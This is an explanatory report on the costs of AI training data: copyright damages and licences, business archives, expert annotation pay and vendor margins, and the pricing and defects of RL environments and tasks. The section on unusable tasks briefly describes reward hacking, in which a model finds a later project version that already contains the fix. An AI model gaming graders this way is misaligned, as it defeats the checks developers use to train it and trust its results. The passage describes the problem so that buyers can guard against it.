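US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 a work, and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began, so much of the web does not qualify.

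Suppose a publisher offers 10,000 registered books at HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 each, or $50 million in all. The developer could instead buy and scan the books, assuming a 50% chance of a claim and a 15% chance of losing it. Or it could use pirated copies, assuming an 80% chance of a claim and an 80% chance of losing it. Defending a case costs $10 million, or $1,000 a book. These probabilities are invented, but the gap between the two routes reflects the rulings so far.

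| Award per book | Expected legal cost per book, bought and scanned | Expected legal cost per book, pirated |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $556 | $1,280 |
| $3,000, as in the Anthropic settlement | $725 | $2,720 |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $2,750 | $20,000 |
| $150,000, the wilful maximum | $11,750 | $96,800 |

On these assumptions, a developer that expects an award of $30,000 or less should buy and scan, unless the publisher's own files are worth thousands of dollars a book more than a scan, which is hard to imagine for ordinary prose. The maximum award for wilful infringement would favour the licence instead, but a developer relying on Alsup's ruling has a decent argument that it acted in good faith. Piracy costs more than the licence if a court awards more than about $7,000 a book, and there is little reason to risk that when a used copy costs a few dollars.

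Whether a licence is cheaper than buying and scanning depends heavily on the law. At an award of $30,000, the licence becomes cheaper once the chance of losing in court reaches 30%. HarperCollins made its deal in 2024, before any US court had ruled on training a chatbot. A buyer who then put the chance of losing at 50% would have expected legal costs of $8,000 a book, which makes a $5,000 licence look reasonable.

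Expected cost also leaves out the size of the worst case. Statutory damages of $150,000 for each of the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would have been $72 billion, and Reuters puts the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions, which implies many more works. A company might sensibly pay well above the expected cost to avoid a small chance of ruin. That helps explain why Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum even after winning on the training claim.

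Buying licences can also create legal risk. If developers routinely buy training licences, plaintiffs can argue that unlicensed training deprives them of real income. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, makes this argument in its brief to Stein. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm, reasoning that owners are entitled to those fees only if the use is unfair. If a higher court disagreed, each licence a developer signs would weaken its fair use defence against rights holders it hasn't paid.

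Once an owner has sued, both sides have reason to settle. In the example above, with a 15% chance of a $30,000 award, the developer expects to lose $5,500 a book, including defence costs. If the publisher's legal costs are the same, it expects to gain $3,500. Any fee between those figures leaves both better off than a trial. Publishers seem to understand that suing can lead to a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the case with a commercial agreement in May 2026. USA Today Co. licenses to Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity, and is suing OpenAI for $250 million. Everything-PR quotes News Corp's chief executive as saying the company will try to get AI companies to pay, or "we'll sue you".

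### Collective licences

The threat of a lawsuit gives an author who holds the rights to only one book little bargaining power. That author could expect $4,500 from the same case but would face millions of dollars in legal costs. The chance of a claim is therefore close to zero, and the developer knows this, so it would offer a fee close to zero.

Small owners are also easy to replace. Suppose the text of 1,000 gardening websites is worth $10 million in total to a developer. If one site refused to sell, the others would cover nearly the same material, and the developer might lose only $1,000 of value. No site could then hope for more than $1,000, so if each contract cost $5,000 to negotiate, there would be no deals. A body that licensed all 1,000 sites could bargain over the full $10 million, an average of $10,000 a site, with one contract.

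A class action pools claims in much the same way. By final approval of the Anthropic settlement, owners had filed claims for 91% of the books it covered, and few of those owners could have afforded to sue alone.

Most collective licences so far pay for use in answers. Yahoo became the first licensee of one such scheme in November 2026 (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Payments depend on how much content the AI product uses, how it uses it, and whether it credits the publisher. Using content to check a fact may earn the publisher less than displaying the text. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body with about 2,200 member publishers, made a deal with the AI company Bria in March 2026 that is optional for members. Bria splits the revenue equally with each publisher, based on how often business customers use that publisher's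 content.

Payment by use suits a search product but is hard to apply to training, because nobody can easily tell which article improved which answer. Splitting a flat fee by word count would be simple but would reward padding.

Voluntary membership also weakens the pool. In the gardening example, if 200 of the sites stayed out and sold separately, the developer could buy from them and do without most of the rest. The owners with the strongest archives have the least reason to join, since they can negotiate alone. US antitrust law also limits how far competitors may agree on prices. The SPUR coalition, which The New York Times joined in October 2026, seeks common standards for licensing deals, which can reduce the cost of negotiating without fixing a fee (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

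Pooling low-value data doesn't make it valuable. Vana, a start-up that lets people contribute personal data to shared pools, has more than a million users, and Quartz reports typical payouts of a few dollars each.

### Private business records

Some of the data that developers want most was never on the web. A company's emails, chat logs, support tickets, code and spreadsheets are useful for training models to do office work because they record how people carried out a project over months, including the mistakes. Both operating companies and start-ups that are closing down can sell these records.

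A failed start-up is unusually willing to sell its files. It has no future business that the resulting model could damage, its creditors want money, and the files would otherwise be deleted.

An invented example shows how low the price of a company's archive might be. A start-up with 40 employees runs for four years, and each employee writes 1,000 words a day for 230 days a year. The archive holds about 37 million words, or 49 million tokens. A buyer offering $50,000 would pay roughly $1,000 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the HarperCollins rate. But the buyer would also have to remove personal details. A person paid $30 an hour to do this, reading 15,000 words an hour, would need about 2,450 hours and cost about $74,000, more than the archive itself. Software is cheaper, but it can miss details that identify someone indirectly, such as a job title next to a date of illness.

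The best-known archive of a failed company is a collection of about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US energy regulator published the emails in 2003, and researchers have used them ever since. Later versions of the collection omit some messages because affected employees asked for their removal. If a developer has already trained a model on a corpus, deleting a file on request leaves the file's influence in the model, where it is hard to remove.

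Selling workplace files raises a consent problem because people other than the seller usually have an interest in them. An employer generally owns what its staff write at work, so it may well be able to sell the copyright. But the messages can contain medical news, complaints about a manager, and customers' secrets that the company promised to protect. Employees wrote them for colleagues to read, and most have no say in the sale and no share of the price.

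US law gives only partial protection. After the online toy shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list in 2000 despite promising not to, Congress restricted bankruptcy sales of consumers' personal information that would break a company's privacy policy. The rule doesn't cover employees' data, and many start-ups close without going through bankruptcy. European data protection law is stricter, because a buyer needs a lawful basis for reusing personal data even if the seller's contract allows it. If the $50,000 archive contains data about European users or employees, the developer could face a legal risk much larger than the price.

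## Pricing expert annotation

A company's files contain what its staff wrote, but seldom record why a lawyer rejected a clause or how a doctor would mark a chatbot's diagnosis, so AI developers pay specialists to provide this information. Developers organise some of the work themselves and buy the rest from vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake, which recruit contractors and deliver finished items in batches.

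### The work and how long it takes

Dzieza (2026), in *你可能會是下個目標* ("You Could Be Next"), interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. The quickest job is ranking, in which a contractor reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. This takes minutes for an everyday question. Specialist grading is slower. The job board aitrainer.work, a weak source, suggests 45–60 minutes for a task that involves checking citations or calculations. Audio can also be slow. One contractor played minute-long clips at a tenth of normal speed to mark when each person spoke, so each clip took at least ten minutes.

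Other contractors write example answers for the AI to imitate. Some also write out each step of their reasoning, phrased as if it were the chatbot's own.

A rubric is a checklist for grading answers. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) explains that software can test whether a program runs, but someone has to specify what makes a legal analysis good, such as citing the right provision or supporting each conclusion with evidence. On one Mercor project, contractors needed several hours to write a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric.

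The items that take longest to write are problems that current models fail. The contractor has to find a weak spot, confirm that the model gets the answer wrong, and supply a correct solution. A retail specialist who wrote problems about inventory software started with a target of eight hours per problem. For one type of debugging problem in a Mercor benchmark, an engineer writes 500–1,000 lines of normal system logs, hides 10–20 lines of symptoms among them, and adds chat records, monitoring software and a reference fix. Some teams spend several 16-hour days inventing the files of a fictional company, but that work is closer to building an RL environment.

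### Cost per accepted item

cost per accepted item = hourly pay × (hours to write + hours to review) ÷ acceptance rate ÷ (1 − vendor's gross margin)

Hourly pay is what the contractor receives. Hours to write include research and corrections, and hours to review include time spent on items that fail. If reviewers earn more than writers, their hours should be priced separately. The acceptance rate is the share of submitted items that the developer can use. Gross margin is the share of the vendor's revenue left after direct costs, mainly contractors' pay.

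Some Mercor projects use software that labels each task as approved, in need of edits or discarded, according to 周. Edits add hours, and discarded tasks lower the acceptance rate.

Pay is the easiest term to find because vendors advertise it. Business Insider's *AI model training needs are changing* gives a range for American generalists. Individual advertisements, such as Mercor's *Food Expert* and OpenTrain AI's *BigLaw Legal AI Training Expert* (2026), give pay for particular specialists. The highest figure comes from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) warns that such listings don't show how common the work is or how many paid hours it offers.

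| Contractor | Pay per hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level generalist in the US | $12.50–15.50 | Undated | Business Insider |
| Food specialist | $35–50 | Undated | Mercor |
| Bilingual specialist in Chinese law | $70–80 | By September 2026 | 周 |
| Software engineer | $70–110 | January 2026 | Mercor |
| Emergency physician | $100–200 | January 2026 | Mercor |
| Condensed-matter physicist | Up to $170 | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
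| Lawyer from a large US firm | $140–400 | August 2026 | OpenTrain AI |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Start-up chief executive, for Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | November 2025 | Slashdot |

The next table applies the formula to three contractors. The hours and acceptance rates are assumptions, and the margin is Mercor's for the second quarter of 2026.

| | Generalist ranks two answers | Doctor writes a question and rubric | Lawyer sets a hard problem with a checked solution |
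|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $15 | $150 | $400 |
| Hours to write | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| Hours to review | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Gross margin | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cost per accepted item (derived) | $7.50 | $1,400 | $9,950 |

The lawyer's problem costs about 1,300 times as much as the generalist's ranking, mainly because it takes 33 times as long and pays 27 times as much per hour. Its lower acceptance rate raises the cost by a further factor of 1.5.

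Once the developer has decided to buy legal problems, the wage matters most. The table below changes one term at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Term changed for the lawyer's problem | Range | Cost per accepted item (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $80 to $400 | $2,000 to $9,950 |
| Hours to write | 3.5 to 16 | $5,500 to $17,900 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% to 30% | $6,600 to $19,900 |
| Gross margin | 27% to 56% | $9,100 to $15,200 |

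For most legal work, $400 an hour is probably too high. Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* listing offers public-interest lawyers $1,750–2,150 per completed task, or $2,600–3,200 with a 33% margin added (derived). At $110 an hour, the average EconoTimes reports for Mercor in October 2026, the formula gives about $2,700, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because the listing's fee excludes review and is paid only for completed tasks, which shifts much of the cost of rejected work to the lawyer. The job site carrying the listing also displayed the fee as an hourly wage, so an automated survey of listings could overstate legal pay many times over.

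### What the vendor keeps

Mercor's accounts are the best public evidence on vendors' costs. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Contractors receive two thirds of revenue, which left Mercor with a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27% in 2025, according to 茄子.

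Mercor's payroll figures fit this account. Two thirds of $614 million works out to about $2.3 million a day (derived), and the company said in May 2026 that it paid contractors more than $14 million a week, or more than $2 million a day.

If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, a developer pays $137 for every $100 of wages at a 27% margin and $149 at 33%. Mercor has told investors to expect a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At those margins, the developer would pay $185 and $227 for the same $100 of wages.

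But labs may not pay that much more for the same work. Mercor attributes the forecast to its growing size and a changing mix of business, and it plans to sell more evaluation and training services to ordinary companies. Its share of what customers pay for expert labour has changed little so far. In 2023 its first customer paid $500 a week for an engineer, and Mercor kept about 30%.

Mercor is badly placed to charge labs a much higher markup, because there are few large buyers and many rival vendors. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* reports that after Meta took a 49% stake in Scale, OpenAI wound down its work with the company and Google planned to leave. It also cites Handshake's description of data labelling as a commodity service with low switching costs. The labs' behaviour suggests that 周 is wrong to argue that vendors with exclusive, effective data now have leverage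 over labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. New rivals can also enter the market quickly if they already have people to recruit, as Handshake and Turing did with their networks of graduates and programmers.

A gross margin also has to cover overheads before it becomes profit. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on inference, the computing needed to run AI models, as on its employees' salaries.

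The evidence on rivals is more about pay than margins, and much of it comes from interested parties. Foody said in September 2025 that Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge, as reported in Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. A headline on aitrainer.work's *Ai Training Industry* page gives Surge's rate as $18–24. Surge has also offered some specialists up to $1,000, so these averages depend heavily on which contractors they include.

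### Are prices rising?

Average hourly pay can rise while every wage stays the same or falls, if experts supply a larger share of the hours. Suppose a vendor buys 80% of its hours from generalists at $30 an hour and 20% from experts at $120, for an average of $48. The next year generalists earn $20, experts still earn $120, and experts supply 60% of the hours. The average rises by two thirds, to $80. At the new wages, the original mix would average $40, 17% less than the year before.

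Mercor's reported average rates don't show a clear rise. They were $95 in September 2025 and $110 in October 2026, but Mercor's own website gave an average contracted rate of $90 in 2026. These averages may weight contracts and hours differently.

Pay has fallen for generalists doing the same work. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, and offered contractors a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who joined the new project told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details it disputed. At Outlier, Scale's contractor platform, effective pay fell from about $50 to about $20 an hour, according to the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, citing a December 2025 investigation.

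Demand for generalists was weakening at the same time. Scale closed its generalist team in Dallas, and Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 data labellers as it moved towards higher-paid specialists. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS.

There is little evidence that specialists' pay for the same work has risen. Mercor advertised $70–110 an hour for software engineers in January 2026, and recruiters were offering up to $120 in October, but the roles may have differed. Mercor's hourly listings reached $185 in November 2025, and civil rights attorneys are now offered $400, but those rates are for different professions, and Surge's $1,000 offer was already public by November 2025.

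Specialist items may still be getting more expensive because they take longer. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 models had improved so much that he was lucky to find one problem a week they couldn't solve. If his weekly hours and wage stayed the same, the labour cost of each rubric rose three- or fourfold.

But vendors push costs down by allowing less time for each problem. The retail specialist's target fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, a 56% cut in the nominal labour cost per problem. She and other contractors met their targets partly by working with the timer off, so recorded hours can understate the labour involved. A developer that brought the work in-house and paid for every hour worked could find it more expensive than the vendor's price implied.

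### What bad work costs

Some of the pressure on contractors comes from vendors quoting a price before they know how long the work will take. According to Dzieza, a lab usually tests a batch on a model, then asks for something slightly different. The new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or tells contractors to hurry.

Rushed contractors have more reason to use chatbots, even though vendors forbid it. The retail specialist asked two chatbots to help write a problem that they couldn't answer, then asked another to make the text sound more human. A developer that unknowingly buys such work pays an expert's wage for text it could generate far more cheaply. If a fifth of the doctor's $1,400 items are worthless chatbot text that reviewers missed, each good item costs $1,750.

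Graders sometimes disagree, so the developer may need to pay for several opinions on each answer. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Halving the error rate therefore takes three times the labour, which raises the cost of a $7.50 ranking to about $22. Extra graders help less if the question is ambiguous, since they may all misread it in the same way.

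Agreement rates can also make a grading system look more accurate than it is. Mercor reported that AI grading matched human review 89% of the time on its APEX benchmark, according to 周. But two graders who each passed a random 80% of answers would agree 68% of the time.

A mistake in the instructions can spoil a whole batch. It would waste $700,000 on a batch of 500 of the doctor's items, but $28,000 on a trial batch of 20. Labs limit this risk by pausing projects while they test what they have bought, though contractors earn nothing during the pause.

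Leaks are rarer but can cost a developer more than the files did. Sacra notes that labs give vendors unreleased prompts, test questions and product plans. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

Exclusivity reportedly multiplies the price of RL environments four- to fivefold. If it does the same for expert data, a leak could make an exclusive dataset worth 75–80% less than the developer paid for it. For a $1 million dataset with a 2% chance of leaking, the expected loss is about $16,000 (derived), excluding the value of any plans or test questions that leak with it.

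### Pay and conditions

Mercor pays $14 million a week to roughly 30,000 active contractors, or about $470 each (derived). At its advertised average of $90 an hour, that is around five hours' work. Either the typical contractor gets very little work, or the average overstates what people earn by giving too much weight to the best-paid contracts.

Contractors told Dzieza about projects that stopped without warning, tasks that appeared in the evening and vanished within minutes, and software that tracked their time to the second. Confidentiality agreements stop them from describing their experience to other employers. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, called this silence the labs' "pricing power". One playwright, however, was making $10,000 a month.

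Scale's contractors have similar complaints. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* describes pay cuts, less work and unpaid onboarding, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes an accusation of wage theft against the company. Some workers reported 40 hours of unpaid onboarding. A contractor who then worked 100 paid hours at $20 an hour would average about $14 an hour over all 140 hours (derived).

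Mercor replies that it offers project work, which can pause or end as a client's needs change, and that many complainants expected a full-time job. Vendors defend time-tracking as a way to record hours accurately and catch cheating. According to 周, Mercor's published policy requires a person to check the screenshots and context before deducting any time.

The legal dispute is over whether these workers are really independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. In all three, they argue that the company controls them closely enough to be their employer. Workers have brought similar suits against Surge and Scale, and Scale is settling. The $16 rate on the Meta project was also below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit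 in states where the minimum was above $16 but would let people already on the project continue.

If courts side with the workers, developers will probably bear some of the cost. If employment taxes and benefits added 20% to pay, the price of the doctor's item would rise from $1,400 to $1,680 at the same margin. Glenn Danas, a lawyer for workers suing Mercor, points out that vendors could recruit in places where people accept lower pay. That would be easy for tagging videos, but much harder for a task that requires a practising American lawyer.

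## Pricing environments and tasks for reinforcement learning

An expert's problem becomes an RL task once it has an environment where a model can attempt it and a grader that scores each attempt without the expert. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second model that applies the expert's rubric. A developer can collect thousands of scored attempts from one purchase, but a flaw in the environment or the grader can spoil all of them.

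### What a buyer gets

The environment supplies the programs and files the model can use, and determines what happens when the model acts. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. One example from Barber and Denain is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another is a code repository frozen just before someone fixed a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests to see whether the model has fixed the bug.

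Vendors often deliver an environment as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The buyer can then start many identical copies and train the model in all of them at once. Buyers also need the environment maintained, because graders turn out to have loopholes and the real application it simulates changes.

Some labs have their own environments and ask vendors only for compatible material, according to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. Other buyers choose a finished product. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* advertises packs that combine invented company data, tools, expert-written assignments, variants of each assignment, and rubrics.

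Most customers use these products for RL. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that RL requests outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Developers can also use the successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which suits labs that don't yet have a large RL system.

### From specification to delivery

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from around mid-2026, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody describes a legal environment that his company built around copies of Google's office programs. An order of this kind starts with a specification of which programs to copy, whether the model will click on the screen or send commands, what work it should learn, and how hard the tasks should be. According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Anthropic requires vendors in most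 domains to use particular technical frameworks.

Engineers then build the applications, which have to respond to what the model does. If the model sends an email, for example, what it sees next in the inbox has to change. As 硅星人Pro explains, the vendor must also restore the original records before the next attempt and stop parallel attempts from mixing their data. Many suppliers still deliver a recording of one person's route through the work, which may not respond if the model takes a different one.

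For the legal environment, lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote scenarios based on their own past projects. They outlined the messages, emails and files that a real case would contain, and AI models helped fill them in. The lawyers then wrote questions, such as one comparing two companies' maximum liability under an oil and petroleum law, and a rubric for each answer.

Before delivering a task, Mercor has the customer's model attempt it ten times and scores the attempts with the rubric. Software and human reviewers then check that better answers get higher scores. Labelbox's *RL environments for faster, better learning* describes a similar cycle of running agents, looking for shortcuts, fixing the task and running the agents again.

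The buyer needs its own acceptance test because its model may find loopholes that the vendor missed. Suppose a lab orders 300 legal tasks. It finds 35 with faulty graders, 15 that nobody can solve, and 40 that its model almost always passes or almost always fails. It accepts the other 210, or 70%.

### Prices in 2026

The best public survey of prices is Barber and Denain's, from early 2026, which had 18 contributors. Several of them agreed that most tasks cost $200–2,000. A founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and that figure came up for especially complex software engineering tasks.

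There is less evidence for environment prices. Barber and Denain took their figure of about $20,000 for a simple website copy from Kourabi and Patel's newsletter, so the two sources count as one. One interviewee gave the estimate of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. None of these figures comes from a published invoice, and some of the people quoted sell environments.

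Foody's figures from mid-2026 are broadly similar. He gave $2,000 as an example price for a custom legal task and $50–10,000 as the range across all tasks. Ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,500, leaving a 25% gross margin on a $2,000 task. At the 33% margin that 茄子 reports for Mercor's second quarter, the price would be about $2,240 (derived).

The average Mercor task probably sells for less than $2,000. Foody said that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. If two labs did so at $2,000 a task, they would spend $200 million a month, more than Mercor's revenue from all its customers, which was running at about $167 million a month.

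硅星人Pro's industry contacts quoted Chinese prices for recorded work in November 2026. They said a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000–3,000 yuan, and a record of a workplace session that includes the full process for around 10,000 yuan.

| Item | Price | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–2,000 | Early 2026 | Several interviews, Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 | Early 2026 | Interviews, Barber and Denain |
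| Simple website copy | About $20,000 | January 2026 | Reported by Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Early 2026 | One interview, Barber and Denain |
| Mercor's tasks | $50–10,000 | Mid-2026 | Disclosed by the seller |
| Record of a user's behaviour, China | $150–440 | November 2026 | Reported by 硅星人Pro, converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar |
| Full workplace session, China | About $1,500 | November 2026 | As above |

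The Chinese quotes are close to the American range for tasks, but the products differ. A recorded session gives a model one example to imitate, but the model can't practise the work unless the seller also supplies a working environment and a grader. A buyer who pays $1,500 for a recording alone therefore gets less than one who pays the same for a complete task. The quotes are also upper figures from people in the trade, so they don't show what a typical Chinese lab pays.

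*The data industry is still immature*, by tomwong001, relays a much higher figure, from a report that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment. The source is weak and second-hand, but the figure isn't absurd, since it could include the tasks or be the price of an exclusive copy.

### Paying for exclusivity

If the $300,000 estimate for a copy of Slack was for a non-exclusive sale, an exclusive copy would cost $1.2–1.5 million at the four- to fivefold premium that founders reported to Barber and Denain (derived). It is unclear from the survey whether its prices are for exclusive or non-exclusive sales, and a mix of the two could explain much of the tenfold spread in task prices. A vendor that spends $1,500 on labour for a task might sell it to one lab for $2,000, or to five labs for $450 each, a total of $2,250.

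The premium for exclusivity makes sense if the vendor would otherwise have four or five customers. But Kourabi and Patel report that almost all environment start-ups focus on one to three customers. A start-up with only one likely buyer gives up nothing by promising exclusivity, so that buyer should be able to negotiate a much smaller premium.

Anthropic seems to have used this position. Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer and under exclusive contracts. They think it wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall, although it then has to manage them all.

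Foody says smaller labs tend to buy ready-made data because it makes little sense for ten of them to commission the same data. His company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers.

A lab can also get exclusivity without paying the premium by building tasks in-house. It still pays the expert $1,500, but it pays its own managers and reviewers instead of a vendor's margin. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing substantially more of this. A large vendor's advantage is that it can staff a project faster than the lab can hire, because it already has a network of experts.

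### The cost of a usable task

cost per usable task = (environment cost ÷ tasks it supports + task cost) ÷ share of tasks usable

The examples below assume that each task costs $1,000 and that 70% of tasks are usable, as in the legal order above. The $200 for preparing a code repository is also an assumption.

| Environment | Environment cost | Tasks | Environment cost per task | Cost per usable task (derived) |
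|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple website copy | $20,000 | 300 | $67 | $1,520 |
| Simple website copy, few tasks | $20,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $4,290 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product | $300,000 | 300 | $1,000 | $2,860 |
| Code repository | $200 | 1 | $200 | $1,710 |

Spread over 300 tasks, the simple website adds only 7% to the price of each task. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* argues that labs are buying tasks, and that an environment is only a way to deliver them. Chakra Labs sells task design, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it for cheap environments. The faithful copy of a complex product, however, costs as much as its tasks.

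An environment may not yield hundreds of good tasks. 硅星人Pro reports that SaaS-Bench, a benchmark from the Chinese data company UniPat, has 106 tasks across 23 business programs, or fewer than five per program. If each program cost $20,000 to copy, the environments alone would cost about $4,300 per task (derived). A benchmark needs far fewer tasks than a training set, so a developer could lower the cost per task by writing more tasks for each program.

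The share of tasks that are usable affects the cost per usable task in every kind of environment. For the simple website, that cost would rise from $1,520 to $2,670 if 40% of the tasks were usable, and fall to $1,190 if 90% were. Some contracts may require the vendor to replace rejected tasks free of charge. The price then already accounts for those rejections, so the buyer should divide the price per task only by the share that passes its own later checks.

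### What makes a task unusable

Some tasks allow reward hacking. For example, a model working in a badly prepared code repository may find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality, and that the first version of a grader rarely has it.

Other tasks are impossible to pass. The instructions may leave out a requirement, or the grader may reject correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so any model that followed the instructions failed.

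A sound task can still be useless if its success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Many RL methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then compare each score with the group's average:

learning signal for one attempt = its score − average score of the group

If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the success. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the computing used.

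The chance that a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate. With 64 attempts and a success rate of 2%, the chance is 73%. At 0.1% it is 6%, so the developer would waste 94% of the groups. This fits the advice several people gave Barber and Denain that the success rate should be at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, a group of 64 attempts would still almost certainly include some failures, so the model could keep learning from the task, but a harder one leaves more room for improvement.

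A task that a model never solves may be impossible or just too hard for now. The vendor can check by asking another expert to solve it without seeing the answer, and giving the model more attempts can also help. seanzcai considers a set of tasks trainable if a model solves none on the first try but 30% within 30 tries. If all the tasks were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt (derived). If the model still solves none after 200 tries, he considers the product a benchmark rather than training material.

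Usability therefore depends partly on the buyer. A task that is too easy for a leading lab may be ideal for a smaller one, so vendors can sell old tasks to labs with weaker models. A lab should measure its own model's success rate on the tasks, because vendors can profit from misleading figures. seanzcai describes data companies that make evaluation tasks artificially harder when current models do well, so that the models still seem to have a lot of room to improve.

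### Evidence on defects

Vendors do not publish their rejection rates, but coding benchmarks have the same components as RL tasks, and outsiders can inspect them. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI chose them from 1,699 candidates after three engineers had checked each one to remove those with vague instructions or unfair tests.

Many bad tasks remained even after this screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of them.

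Most of the defective tasks had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the instructions, so a correct solution with any other name failed. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited tasks. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the instructions, and 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model struggled with, which are more likely to be broken, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of all 500 (derived). This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have graders that accept incomplete work.

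OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to screen all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and flagged 286 for closer review. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of it. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is a narrower category because a task with a lax grader is broken but still solvable.

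A buyer of coding tasks taken from public repositories might therefore plan for 65–85% to be sound, before removing any that are too easy or too hard for its model. The share could be higher for tasks that experts write from scratch, because developers wrote the tests in public repositories to check one particular change, not every possible solution. But bespoke tasks have had less public scrutiny than a famous benchmark, and some are evidently poor. Chinese labs have started testing whether purchased data improves their models and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess, 硅星人Pro reports.

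Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab that buys a broken task loses both the purchase price and the money it spends on computing for the attempts, which may cost more than the task itself.

### Reuse and obsolescence

OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent. Kourabi and Patel describe these as one-time purchases that OpenAI can reuse to train later models. Logs of old attempts are also reused in mid-training.

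Tasks stop being useful sooner because models learn to solve them. If a share *s* of the tasks stays useful from one model to the next, the average task serves 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) models. If half stay useful each time, the average task serves two models, so the $1,520 task from the simple website costs $760 per model. If only a fifth stay useful, it costs about $1,220 per model.

The best public evidence on how quickly tasks become too easy comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where the top models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the rise was steady, the average pass rate crossed the 70% discard point after about six and a half months (derived). Some tasks would have become too easy much earlier, and others would still have been useful at that point.

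That estimate may be too short for private tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is public, so models may have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI found only a few such cases in SWE-Bench Pro, but every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from SWE-bench Verified. Private tasks avoid this problem unless they leak or a buyer publishes them.

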